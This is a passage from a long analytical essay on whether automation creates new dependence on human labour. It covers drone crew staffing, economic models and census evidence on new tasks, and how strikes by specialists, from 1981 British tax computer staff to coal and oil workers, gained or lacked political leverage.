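The Board gave two main reasons for these numbers. The first was that commanders used the aircraft in ways nobody had planned. The original plan was for about 20 patrols to do reconnaissance and find targets. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan found that a drone could watch a road for hours, follow the people who had planted a bomb and, once drones were armed, attack them without waiting for another aircraft. Demand rose to 85 round-the-clock patrols. The Board observed that autonomous systems are often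 brittle when people use them for something new, and that the usual response had been to add staff to work around the limitations. These staff were in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators.

The second reason was that hardly anyone had tried to save labour. Engineers had built prototypes to show that remote control worked, and had given little thought to which of the crew's tasks a computer could take over. The Pentagon then rushed those prototypes to war.

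Both reasons suggest that many of the 170 jobs were temporary. The Board thought software could handle take-off, landing and routine navigation, so one operator could manage several aircraft. Aircraft that monitored their own condition would be more reliable and need fewer maintainers. Software could also help analysts get through more material. The Board still wanted a person to supervise operations and decide when to fire.

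Automating the flying alone would not have reduced staffing much. A patrol without pilots or sensor operators would still have needed roughly 145 people. Any large reduction had to come from maintenance and analysis, but analysis was growing. The extra data from the Predator had increased the number of analysts by 30 per cent, although only 5 per cent of that data reached soldiers on foot.

The Board warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. A new machine changes what people do and what they have to learn. The new arrangement may still need fewer people, and the Board expected autonomy to cut staffing dramatically.

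*Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2020 report by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the air force still had fewer drone pilots and sensor operators than its targets required and was offering them money to stay. Officials were particularly worried about losing sensor operators to well-paid private jobs. The air force also had too few instructors, partly because it had calculated how many it needed from a course of 49 training days that now lasted 83. By May 2024 officials told the GAO that they had enough drone crews because so many had stayed, and enough instructors because the number of crews to train had changed.

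### Why a fighter is a poor comparison

A fighter needs mechanics, planners and forecasters as well as the one or two people in its cockpit, so a comparison with the Predator's 170 people would have to include them all.

A comparison with a fighter would also have to cover the same work. The figure of 170 people is for a round-the-clock patrol with four aircraft, or about 42 people per aircraft. A fighter pilot usually flies for only a few hours, so keeping a fighter over the same road day and night would require several aircraft, a rota of pilots and probably tankers to refuel them in the air. If the fighter recorded video, someone would also have to study it. Without its 52 analysts, the Predator patrol had about 30 people per aircraft.

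Such a comparison might well show that the drone reduced the number of people needed. The air force spokesman thought that even the Predator and the Global Hawk couldn't be compared, because they collect such different amounts of information.

Many of the 170 may also have been doing work that had not existed before. Few air forces had ever tried to watch one road for weeks. Once drones made this affordable, commanders wanted more of it, just as customers had wanted more cotton cloth when its price fell. The drones required maintainers, and also analysts as long as commanders wanted the information. But most of these people had not taken over from a displaced fighter pilot. They were needed for a new activity that the drones had led to.

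### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are far smaller and cheaper than a Predator. They have taken over much of the scouting and some of the work of artillery. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia announced a similar branch in 2025, but both countries were still recruiting infantry.

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it through video goggles and often works with a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives. Workshops behind the front repair the equipment and adapt it when the enemy finds a way to jam the radio link. A drone that explodes on its target must be replaced rather than maintained, so manufacturing makes up a larger share of the work than it does for the Predator. Many of the people who make the drones are civilians and are not counted as soldiers.

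Ground robots have replaced soldiers in some of the most dangerous jobs. They carry ammunition and food to forward positions and bring back the wounded, on routes where a truck or a group on foot would attract drones. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only aerial drones and ground robots, without infantry. Armies publicise their successes more readily than their failures, and capturing one position is easier than holding a front.

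The robots' human operators could work from somewhere safer. An army that loses fewer soldiers needs fewer replacements, so the robots could reduce its need for people even if each one required as many workers as the soldiers it replaced.

### Did the need fall or move?

McGrath's totals show that the motorised American army in Europe had many more non-combat troops in 1945 than the army of 1918. His percentages alone are not enough to establish this, because the support share of an army can rise while the army itself shrinks. Between 1918 and 1945, the number of combat troops fell by about 156,000 and the number of other troops rose by about 446,000. If all the 1918 engineers whose classification is doubtful are counted as logistics troops, the number of combat troops instead rose slightly and the number of other troops rose by about 205,000.

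After 1945, the numbers of combat and non-combat troops both fell sharply. Non-combat troops numbered about 1.3 million in Europe at the end of the Second World War, 233,000 in the Gulf in 1991 and 167,000 in Iraq and Kuwait in 2005, including contractors. The whole army shrank from six million to about 570,000 by 1991. New support roles did not replace all the old ones.

Machines were only one reason for this. The wars were smaller, and governments also set the size of their armies by the strength of their rivals. A fairer test would compare how many people it took to do the same military job with old and new equipment, including the workers who built the equipment. The figures here don't allow even a rough comparison of that kind. They are better evidence that new work appeared than that there was as much work as before.

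Mass armies had always needed suppliers, too. The French decree of 1793 that sent young men to fight also ordered married men to make weapons and move provisions, and women to make tents and clothes. Machines changed which supplies and skills armies needed.

Some of the people in support roles were also easier to spare than riflemen. In November 1918 the American army broke up a newly arrived combat division to find men for its supply services. In the winter of 1944–5, after heavy infantry losses, it moved men the other way. Lieutenant General John Lee, who ran the supply organisation in Europe, gave each of his units a quota of men to hand over. By mid-January, with some exceptions, any enlisted man in a non-combat unit could be transferred to the infantry.

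## The economics of new tasks

We cannot tell from army records whether tanks and drones created as much work as they saved, but economists have tried to answer that question for automation across the American economy. One estimate is that new tasks made up for the work lost to automation in the forty years after the Second World War, but for only half of the work lost in the thirty years after that.

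For a long time, many economists thought the question hardly needed asking. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss coined the term "theory of the Lump of Labour" to mock the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The usual argument against that belief, which Herbert Simon relied on, is that people find more things to buy as they get richer, so there is always more to do. But Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labour keeps up with output only if the labour share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers, stays the same. That share was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level, since the early 2000s.

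The number of people who provide a service can collapse even while customers keep buying it. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which had a monopoly on the American telephone network, installed mechanical switches that could connect calls without an operator. It did this in one city after another, and in each city the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade.

### The task model

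*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a model that suits cases like this. The model represents production as a series of tasks on a line from N − 1 to N. The further along the line a task lies, the better people are at it compared with machines. Capital, meaning machines and software, does every task up to a point I, and labour does the rest.

Two kinds of innovation can change this arrangement. Automation moves I up the line, so capital takes over tasks that people did. This reduces the demand for labour, an outcome called the displacement effect. The other kind increases N by adding new tasks at the top of the line, where people have the greatest advantage. This raises the demand for labour and is called the reinstatement effect. Because the line stays the same length, its lower end also moves up, and the oldest tasks drop out of production.

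The labour share depends on how the two sides divide the tasks and on what each side costs:

s = 1 / (1 + [(1 − Γ) / Γ] × [r / w]^(1 − σ))

Here s is the labour share. Γ (gamma) is the proportion of tasks that labour does, weighted by how productive labour and capital are at their respective tasks. The cost of capital, r, is the price of hiring a machine divided by its productivity, and w is the wage divided by the productivity of labour. The last term, σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can use more of one task and less of another when prices change. If σ is below one, they cannot do this easily, and a rise in wages increases the labour share as long as machines do not take over more tasks.

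In the simplest case, σ is one. The exponent is then zero, so prices have no effect and the labour share equals Γ. The weights also disappear, so Γ equals the length of labour's part of the line, N − I. The table starts with N at 1 and I at 0.4.

| | All tasks | Capital does | Labour does | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| After automation | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
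| New tasks go to labour | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |
| New tasks go to capital | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 and 1 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, labour recovers everything it lost by gaining the new tasks between 1 and 1.1. It gets none of its old tasks back, and capital loses the obsolete tasks between 0 and 0.1.

Workers can earn more from a smaller share of an industry's output if output grows enough. Suppose an industry produces goods worth £100 million and its workers receive £60 million. If automation then reduces their share to a half, output has to reach £120 million for the workers as a group to receive £60 million again. If the machines raise output only to £110 million, the workers get £55 million. Automation can therefore make an industry more productive and still reduce its demand for labour. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly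 cheaper than the people it replaces, because it takes as many tasks from them as a much cheaper machine would but adds very little output.

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always lowers the labour share and that new tasks always raise it. The second conclusion follows from their definition of a new task as one at which labour has the advantage. They acknowledge in a footnote that some new tasks favour capital. In the last row of the table, where the new tasks do favour capital, the labour share stays at 0.5, as it would if nobody had invented them. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore assume the second premise of the argument from new dependency, that there will be new roles machines cannot fill. Their model can show how much depends on this assumption, but any evidence for it has to come from the historical record.

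### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to estimate both effects from American data. They expressed the estimates as percentages of labour demand, which they measured by the total wages employers paid.

| | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year | Net effect, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

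These small numbers add up. With nothing to offset it, displacement in the first period would have reduced the demand for labour by more than a sixth over the forty years, other things being equal. The net loss in the second period was about 10 per cent over thirty years. Displacement accelerated most in manufacturing. Productivity also grew more slowly after 1987, so output growth did less to make up for labour's smaller share of output.

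The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote its memorandum near the middle of the first period. If the estimates are roughly right, its members had good reason to think that machines were taking over a great deal of work, but they overlooked the new tasks that were creating almost as much. The later figures show that this balance was not permanent. The same forecast made in 1987 would also have been wrong about mass unemployment, but less wrong about the demand for labour.

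How far we can rely on this depends on the method, because nobody has a record of the tasks Americans performed in 1947. Acemoglu and Restrepo worked backwards from each industry's labour share. They estimated how much of the change in that share was due to changes in wages and the cost of capital, taking σ as 0.8, and attributed the rest to a change in how tasks were divided between labour and capital. They also assumed that over any five years an industry either automated or added new tasks, but not both. They therefore counted an unexplained fall in its labour share over that time as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

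Reinstatement does not include hiring that results only from growth or from customers shifting their spending between industries. This exclusion is useful here because it leaves out most people who, like the seamstress, got work because cloth was cheap.

The main difficulty is that things other than tasks can affect an unexplained remainder. If a few firms come to dominate an industry and raise their prices, profits take a larger part of its income and the labour share falls, even if no machine has replaced anybody. Moving the most labour-intensive part of production abroad has the same effect. A union that wins its members a larger part of the profits could raise the labour share, and the method might mistakenly record that gain as new tasks. Since unions in the United States were much weaker in 2017 than in 1947, some of what looks like faster displacement could be a loss of bargaining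 power with causes other than automation.

The estimates have some independent support. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that labour's share of tasks tended to fall in industries with more robots or more routine jobs to automate, and to rise in industries with more new job titles. The remainder is therefore unlikely to be all noise or all market power. These correlations do not show whether reinstatement after 1987 was 0.35 per cent a year or, say, 0.5.

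The five-year assumption causes a different problem, which is that the table probably understates both displacement and reinstatement. If a factory replaces a hundred people with machines and hires twenty technicians to maintain them within the same five years, the method records only the difference, as displacement, and no reinstatement. These technicians are the people the argument from new dependency is about, and the estimates are least able to detect them when they are hired at the same time as the machines are installed.

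### Counting people in new jobs

A more direct approach is to look for people whose jobs did not exist before. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles and adds a title once enough people report it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Most researchers have had to estimate how many people hold new titles, because the public census files list only broad occupations. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5 per cent of its workers had new jobs.

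Autor and colleagues used people's own descriptions of their jobs, taken from the complete American censuses of 1940 and 1950 and from confidential responses to a large annual survey, mostly from 2011 to 2023. They used software to match each description to the closest title in the index, and required a closer match if the title was new.

They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in the recent survey had jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about one in three, partly because it assumes that a new title has its full number of workers from the start. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers had jobs introduced since 1930. Given the longer period since 1970, new work seems to have accumulated about as fast in recent decades as in the 1930s and 1940s, although the researchers warn against reading much into the comparison because new jobs fill at an uneven rate.

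This need not contradict the estimate that reinstatement has weakened. A job title is not the same as a task, and the 18.3 per cent figure does not measure how much work machines took over in the same period. Some new titles may also be new names for old jobs. The count misses changes in work that kept its old title, as when a machinist learned to manage a numerically controlled machine tool when castings were uneven, or a loom mechanic had twice as many looms to repair. It also excludes military occupations, so the air force analysts who watched the Predator's video would not appear among the new workers.

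According to the paper, new work differs from more of the old kind partly in who does it. Workers under 30 are the most likely to have new jobs, and those between 55 and 64 are the least likely. Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, someone with an advanced degree is 2.9 percentage points more likely to have a new job than someone who finished only high school. These patterns fit Akst's remark that the new job goes to someone other than the pointsman. For example, a telephone operator who lost her job to a switch at 50 was not the most likely person to become an expert on switches.

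People in new jobs also earned more than others, by an average of 17 per cent in the recent data and 9 per cent in 1950. Most of this difference exists because new titles are common in occupations that pay well anyway. When the researchers compared people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county, the difference shrank to about 1.8 per cent in the recent data and 1.4 per cent in 1950. In the recent data, it was nearly 4 per cent for jobs connected with new technology and 1 per cent for other new jobs.

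The researchers think these workers earn more because they have useful skills that few others have learned yet, but new jobs may also attract unusually able people who would have earned more in any job. To test this, the researchers traced about a third of workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 one. Those who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more in 1950 than similar workers who had not, even after allowing for whether they were in new work in 1950. They were still somewhat ahead after the researchers also accounted for each person's 1940 pay. That suggests they had learned something of lasting value, although they may instead have been more able in ways that had not yet affected their pay in 1940.

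A third difference is that the pay advantage wears off. In the recent data, jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid almost 5 per cent more than comparable jobs that already existed in 1970. Jobs introduced between 1980 and 2000 paid about 1.6 per cent more, and those from the 1970s paid slightly less than the old ones. The advantage probably fades because other people learn the skill and it stops being scarce. The newest jobs could instead be permanently better than earlier ones, but the researchers found the same decline with age among jobs connected with technology and jobs unconnected with it, and it would be a coincidence if both had been improving in step. The data cannot show how much of the decline comes from skills becoming more common and how much from falling demand for outdated skills.

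The fourth finding concerns where new work comes from. During the Second World War, the American government paid for large factories to make war supplies, many of them outside established manufacturing centres. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that received none. In 1940 the two groups had the same proportion of people in new kinds of jobs. By 1950 the proportion was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap was about twice as large within manufacturing. Almost all the extra new jobs were connected with technology. Many probably went to local people, since workers who lived in these counties in 1940 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be in new kinds of jobs ten years later. The effect is modest, but there is good evidence that the factories caused it, because the two groups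 started level.

In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, which were roughly in the middle of the pay scale. Now more than four in ten have professional or managerial jobs, the two best-paid groups. MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the research, adds that recent new jobs for people without a college degree are more often in health and personal services, and that these tend to be less specialised and worse paid than the earlier production and clerical jobs.

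### Do machines create the new tasks?

Autor and colleagues describe new work as a countervailing force to the loss of jobs through automation. The second premise of the argument from new dependency is very similar but stronger, since it also requires that the machines be the reason for the new roles. New work could offset the jobs lost to automation even if automation didn't create it.

In the 2019 model, I and N can change independently. A firm can automate a tenth of its tasks without changing N, and N can increase in a year when nobody automates anything, because new tasks come from innovations other than automation. In the wartime factories, for example, new jobs appeared when the government wanted aircraft and munitions quickly, whether or not a machine had already put anyone out of work.

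The job titles support the same conclusion. Autor and colleagues used a language model to decide which new titles were connected with new technology, then checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model 95 per cent of the time. Wind turbine erectors and database administrators counted as connected with technology, while drama therapists and conference planners did not. In the recent data, only about a third of the people in new work, or 6 per cent of all workers, had jobs connected with technology, compared with nearly half of those in new work in 1950. Even within that 6 per cent, many jobs exist because a technology did something new, and it may not have displaced any worker.

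The share of workers who meet the definition of a new dependency could therefore be well below 6 per cent. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out everyone who maintains or supplies machines under an old job title. No good estimate exists, and neither line of research was designed to produce one.

Automation may still be indirectly connected to new tasks. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models firms that choose between developing automation and inventing new tasks for labour. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so the cost of using labour falls relative to what it brings in. This makes replacing another worker less profitable and inventing a task that uses labour more profitable. Firms shift their research towards new tasks, and the labour share recovers. If they shift too far, labour becomes expensive again and automation becomes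 more profitable. Under the right conditions, the economy settles into steady growth in which automation and the creation of new tasks keep pace with each other.

British employers responded to strikes by commissioning machines, much as the second half of this account would predict. The first half is less comforting than it looks, because workers have to become cheap before anyone has a reason to invent new work for them. Those workers may also lack the skills for the new tasks. In a version of the model with workers of different skills, inequality increases when either automation or the creation of new tasks speeds up, which fits the finding that new jobs go disproportionately to the highly educated.

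In a short summary of their argument for MIT, Acemoglu and Restrepo called the tendency of cheaper labour to encourage new tasks a powerful force towards balanced growth, but said there was no guarantee that it would be powerful enough. Their later estimates give some reason to doubt that it is. If cheaper labour reliably encouraged new tasks, faster displacement after 1987 should eventually have produced faster reinstatement. Instead reinstatement fell from 0.47 to 0.35 per cent a year. The response may be slow, or something such as a shortage of people with the right education may have held it back. But a correction that takes more than thirty years, which is most of a working life, would come too late for many of the people who lost their jobs.

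The model also has a second possible outcome, in which firms eventually automate every task because capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. The return to balance therefore requires people to remain worth hiring for the new tasks even after machines have improved. Restrepo examined this condition again for AI in 2025.

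## When a new job gives people political leverage

A job can be new and well paid, like many of those Autor and colleagues counted, without giving workers political leverage. If the people who install wind turbines stopped work, the existing turbines would keep running. The stoppage would slow growth in the electricity supply over several years, so a government could wait before responding.

Workers have leverage only if they can do damage before they run out of money and if replacing them would take a long time. They also have to act together, because one missing technician is only an inconvenience. And their employer must have nobody else to turn to, such as a foreign supplier, a contractor, the army or colleagues who stay at work.

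### What it costs to refuse

An employer gains by refusing a demand if meeting it would cost more than the daily loss from the strike multiplied by the number of days needed to replace the strikers.

Suppose a strike costs a port 10 million a day. Labourers whom the port can replace in 3 days can inflict a loss of 30 million, while specialists who take 300 days to replace can inflict a loss of 3 billion. If either group made a demand that would cost the port 500 million, the port would save money by refusing the labourers but giving in to the specialists, even though both strikes do the same damage each day.

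Each of the other conditions changes either the daily loss or the number of days. The figures in the table are also invented, and meeting the demand would again cost the employer 500 million.

| Who is on strike | Loss per day | Days of loss | Total loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers | 10 million | 3 | 30 million | Refuse |
| Specialists | 10 million | 300 | 3 billion | Concede |
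| Specialists, while supervisors do nine-tenths of their work | 1 million | 300 | 300 million | Refuse |
| Specialists who can afford 90 days without pay | 10 million | 90 | 900 million | Concede |
| The same specialists, when the employer has 60 days' stock | 10 million | 30 | 300 million | Refuse |

The specialists in the third row are as hard to replace as those in the second, but they lose because the employer can get by without replacing them.

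Employers may fight a strike that costs them more than the demand would, either to discourage the next strike or because other workers would ask for the same rise. A ruler whom strikers want to remove may refuse to give in however much the strike costs. The rule of comparing the two costs is most useful for asking which part of the calculation a new machine has changed.

American unions seem to consider the risk of replacement when deciding whether to strike. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, a study of more than 300 major strikes in the 1980s, found that employers were less likely to hire replacements when labour was scarce and when the strikers were experienced. Unions were less likely to strike where the predicted risk of replacement was higher. They could instead hold out, staying at work without a new contract while they negotiated.

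### Computer staff in the British civil service

On 9 March 1981 about 273,400 British civil servants went on strike for a day, according to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament. They made up just over half of the non-industrial civil service, which excludes manual workers. The Christian Science Monitor's *British civil servants march after talks fail* reports that the unions had asked for a 15 per cent pay rise and that the government's limit was 7 per cent.

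The unions already had an example of how much a few workers could delay. In 1980, industrial action by 27 operators and data staff and 10 programmers at a computer centre in Birmingham had delayed pay rises for doctors and dentists (Hansard 1980). After the one-day strike in 1981, the unions called small groups out on strike for much longer. According to an activist account posted by ludd (2010), 5,000 computer workers were on strike, less than 1 per cent of the civil service. Their colleagues each contributed about $2.10 a week, so the strikers received 85 per cent of their usual pay and could stay out for months.

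The Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that by the end of June the dispute had delayed between £4 billion and £4.5 billion of government revenue (Hansard has his estimate for each department). Most of it was income tax and national insurance. Yet according to Hansard, only 2,149 Inland Revenue staff (3 per cent) were on indefinite strike or temporarily off duty without pay on 11 June. Many more had stopped work for a day or two.

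The government would have had to find large numbers of people who already knew the tax centres' routines, as well as people with rare computing skills. When an MP suggested hiring outside computer operators, Howe replied that operators were a small proportion of the staff the centres needed. Hansard reports that he also doubted clerical recruits with no relevant experience would help.

The strike caused considerable disruption, but the government lost much less than £4 billion. It expected to receive most of the delayed tax eventually and could borrow in the meantime. According to Hansard, over three-quarters of the revenue due was still coming in, partly through alternative payment arrangements. Ministers estimated that if the strike lasted until the end of July, the extra interest would come to £140 million, which Hansard gives as 3.5 per cent of the year's pay for non-industrial civil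 servants.

On that pay bill, the difference between 15 and 7 per cent was worth about £320 million a year. After nearly five months, refusing the full claim had therefore cost the government less in interest than paying it for one year would have. That comparison excludes other damage, such as disruption at airports and defence bases. But the final settlement, which Hansard records as 7 per cent plus £30 a head, was close to the government's limit. If the £30 was an annual sum, it cost about £16 million a year. The government also appointed a retired judge, Sir John Megaw, to lead an inquiry into how to set future civil service pay, although Hansard shows that ministers had offered an inquiry before the unions settled.

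A government that could not borrow might have conceded far more. The strikers had stopped money from arriving, but lenders could replace it within days, and the government did not have to train anyone first.

Strikes also harmed people with little influence over ministers. A strike at the computer centre in Livingston delayed 160,000 payments to unemployed people by up to four days. During another strike, at Newcastle, staff in benefit offices processed new claims by hand, according to Hansard. This reduced both the harm to claimants and the pressure on the government.

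Ministers knew they had created a weak point. Lord Soames, who was responsible for the civil service, acknowledged in March that strikers could target some of the computer centres (Hansard). Treasury papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation include proposals to consider taxing strike pay and to stop deducting union dues from wages. Both would have made a long strike harder to finance. A 1988 review, also published by the foundation, set out plans to collect value-added tax directly from the largest payers if a strike stopped the normal system. It noted that the computer operators who handled freight clearance were not civil servants, and that changes in the law had made them much less likely to strike in sympathy.

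### When managers can run the machines

Before telephone companies installed automatic switches, their operators had the kind of leverage that British tax staff wanted. In April 1919 about 8,000 operators in New England went on strike and halted most of the region's telephone service, because managers could not connect everybody's calls themselves. The operators won a pay rise within a week.

By August 1983 customers dialled most calls themselves, and AT&T could operate for weeks without most of its workforce. About 675,000 employees went on strike that month and stayed out for about three weeks, but most direct calls went through as usual. Managers helped callers who needed an operator, while repairs and new lines had to wait. The unions still won a pay rise, and a longer strike would have done more damage as faults accumulated.

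The new jobs had not given the strikers the same leverage. AT&T depended on people to install lines and repair equipment, but it could postpone much of that work, which it had never been able to do with connecting calls.

Oil refineries became similarly resistant to strikes. Because pumps and automatic controls keep the oil moving, a few people can watch over a very large plant on an ordinary day. In 1962–63 Shell used supervisors and technical staff to run its refinery near Houston through a strike of about a year. When about 60,000 American oil workers struck in 1980, companies again kept most of their refineries operating, with managers working long shifts. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to these managers too, but a company only needs them to keep the refinery running until the strikers' savings run out.

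Air traffic controllers should have been harder to replace, because training one takes years. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 American controllers walked out. Their union wanted a large pay rise and a 32-hour week. Federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who did not.

The government cut the number of flights and handled the rest with supervisors, military controllers and members of the workforce who had stayed or come back, so it did not need to find 11,000 trained controllers in two days. Airlines were soon flying about three-quarters of their normal schedule, although the government took years to rebuild the workforce. The controllers had relied on the time needed to train a full replacement, but their leverage depended on how long it would take to restore a tolerable service.

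Airlines and passengers bore much of the harm from the strike, which made it easier for Reagan to refuse the air traffic controllers' demands. He also had reasons to refuse that had little to do with aviation, since giving in to an illegal strike could have encouraged other federal employees to strike. Several other groups whose help might have changed the outcome, including most pilots, kept working.

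### Coal and oil

In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued more broadly that coal had helped workers win mass democracy and that the switch to oil had then weakened them. He developed the argument in a 2011 book of the same name.

Coal travelled from a few districts, along a few railways and canals, to the factories and power stations that burned it. Many people worked at the main junctions, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off energy to everyone further along. Miners also had some independence, because in many mines they worked underground in pairs, out of sight of any manager, and decided for themselves where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally.

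These strikes alarmed powerful people. After a massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family hired Mackenzie King, who wrote that a sudden stoppage of mines and railways would paralyse a nation more effectively than a blockade. King later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state. Mitchell thinks fear of such stoppages helped persuade industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and welfare programmes.

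Oil gave workers fewer opportunities than coal to gain political leverage by interrupting the energy supply. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so companies needed fewer workers for each unit of energy, and those workers were above ground under supervision. Pumps moved the oil through pipelines, and ships could burn it without stokers. Tankers often left port without a final destination and could pick up oil elsewhere if a strike closed one field. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, where blocking the trunk stops everything, and the oil network to an electrical grid, where energy can take another route if one is blocked.

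In terms of the replacement-time rule, an oil company could replace the output of a field on strike before it replaced any of the strikers. After the Second World War, American planners used Marshall Plan funds to help Europe switch from coal to oil, and Mitchell cites evidence that they did so partly to weaken the coal miners.

Several of his own examples suggest a different cause for the oil workers' defeats. During the Iraqi uprising of 1948, workers occupied K3, a pumping station where the pipelines to Haifa and Tripoli divided. K3 supplied fuel to other pumping stations, and the union posted guards to stop any fuel from leaving. After the workers had kept K3 closed for two weeks, the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. The workers then set out for Baghdad, about 250 kilometres away, but the police trapped them at Fallujah.

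In Haifa in 1936, the British broke a strike by using Royal Navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery. Saudi oil workers who went on strike in 1956 demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. The American oil company Aramco identified their leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them.

Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, thinks these cases undermine Mitchell's explanation. The oil workers had found places to stop the flow, and they lost because companies and governments used force against them. Labban also asks why governments could interrupt supplies, as Arab states did in 1973, if the properties of oil made interruption so difficult. Mitchell's comparison with a grid partly answers this, because customers can avoid one closed oilfield more easily than a cut by several exporting countries at once. But a government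 can also close its own wells without police being sent to reopen them.

Labban accuses Mitchell of choosing strikes selectively. Mitchell's book passes over the Mexican oil strikes of the 1930s, which ended with the industry being nationalised in 1938, although his 2009 article lists the 1937 strike among the decisive ones. Labban also objects that Mitchell pays too little attention to parties, newspapers and shared political ideas. Workers in different industries needed some reason to support one another, and being connected by a railway was not enough.

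Iran is the strongest counterexample to a simple contrast between coal and oil. Jafari estimates in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* that the oil industry employed 2.3 per cent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors. Oil workers began striking in September 1978. By early January, production had fallen from between five and six million barrels a day to about a quarter of Iran's own winter needs. The army and government ministries ran short of fuel, and the shah lost the oil revenue that financed his state.

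American companies had kept their refineries running with white-collar staff, but in Iran many white-collar employees joined the strike. In Ahwaz they elected 60 representatives, who kept in touch with the blue-collar strike committee at the Abadan refinery. Soldiers forced some oilfield workers at bayonet point to keep working, but those workers struck in mid-December. When officials threatened strikers with dismissal, more than 6,000 resigned.

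*Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), a journal article about the same strikes, argues that their scale counts against Mitchell's generalisation about oil. But the Iranian strikers also had a mass revolutionary movement around them. One successful case shows that oil workers can have enormous leverage, but does not show how often they do.

Coal did not guarantee leverage either. Miners at Fushun, a huge mine in Manchuria under Japanese control, supplied coal to an industrial empire but did not gain anything like democracy. *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance* (Spiro, 2024) introduces a discussion of the historian Victor Seow's work on the mine. Seow counted 26 major strikes there between 1914 and 1930, but managers developed ways to watch and control the workers' movements. The historian Mark Hendrickson, another contributor, notes that successful strikes at Fushun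 lasted three days at most and needed at least 500 participants.

British coal miners gained and then lost political leverage, though they dug the same fuel throughout. They won large pay rises after a strike in 1972 caused power cuts, and their strike in 1974 helped bring down a government. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government backed away from closing pits rather than face another strike. Over the next few years, large stocks of coal built up at the power stations. When most miners struck in March 1984, the stations had enough coal for months and burned more oil. Most miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The strikers went back to work a year later without an agreement.

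New machinery cannot explain most of this reversal. In *Technical Change and the Transformation of Work*, Tomaney (1991) studied the coal industry's computerisation from the mid-1970s and concluded that its restructuring owed as much to beliefs about undisciplined British labour as to technical requirements. Large coal stockpiles probably did more than any other change to weaken the strike.

Mitchell is probably right that oil made energy supplies less vulnerable to most local strikes. His critics are also right that this does not determine who wins. Technology affects how much damage workers can do, but they can win concessions only if enough of them stay united and nobody forces them back to work.

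### A few specialists or many workers

The oil terminal at Tripoli in Lebanon shows why the number of workers matters even when a strike could do a lot of damage. A Lebanese official whom Mitchell quotes complained that one cotton mill in the city employed four times as many people as the terminal and refinery together. Two million tons of oil passed through Tripoli each year, but the company could buy the cooperation of the people who handled it without doing much for the rest of the city.

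The British civil service figures illustrate how cheap such a separate bargain can be. A pay bill of £4 billion for about 540,000 people averages about £7,400 each. Doubling the pay of 5,000 computer workers would therefore have cost roughly £37 million a year, against £320 million for giving everybody the extra 8 per cent. A government that depended only on those 5,000 would have had good reason to pay them generously and ignore their colleagues.

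Specialists often use their leverage only to seek gains for their own group. In 1981, American air traffic controllers wanted better pay and shorter hours for controllers. In Lancashire, the spinners' union defended the position of the minders, who ran the spinning machines, over the piecers who worked beside them. When the US Air Force ran short of drone crews, it offered them money to stay, which did nothing for other service members.

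Even a very large group of workers may win rights that cover only its own members. British coal mining employed more than a million people before the First World War, and in 1912 about a million miners went on strike for a minimum wage. Parliament passed a minimum wage law within weeks, but it covered only coal miners. Miners also made up a large part of the electorate in many districts, which gave politicians reasons to listen to them that would not apply to a group of 5,000 specialists. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the miners' strikes from that of their votes, and Mitchell's account of universal suffrage depends on the strikes having mattered a great deal.

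The British computer staff shared their leverage with other civil servants because they were striking over a common pay claim and living on their colleagues' contributions. Every civil servant therefore had a stake in the strike, though only a few could carry it out. If the computer staff had accepted a private settlement, the contributions would presumably have stopped and they would have had few allies in the next dispute.

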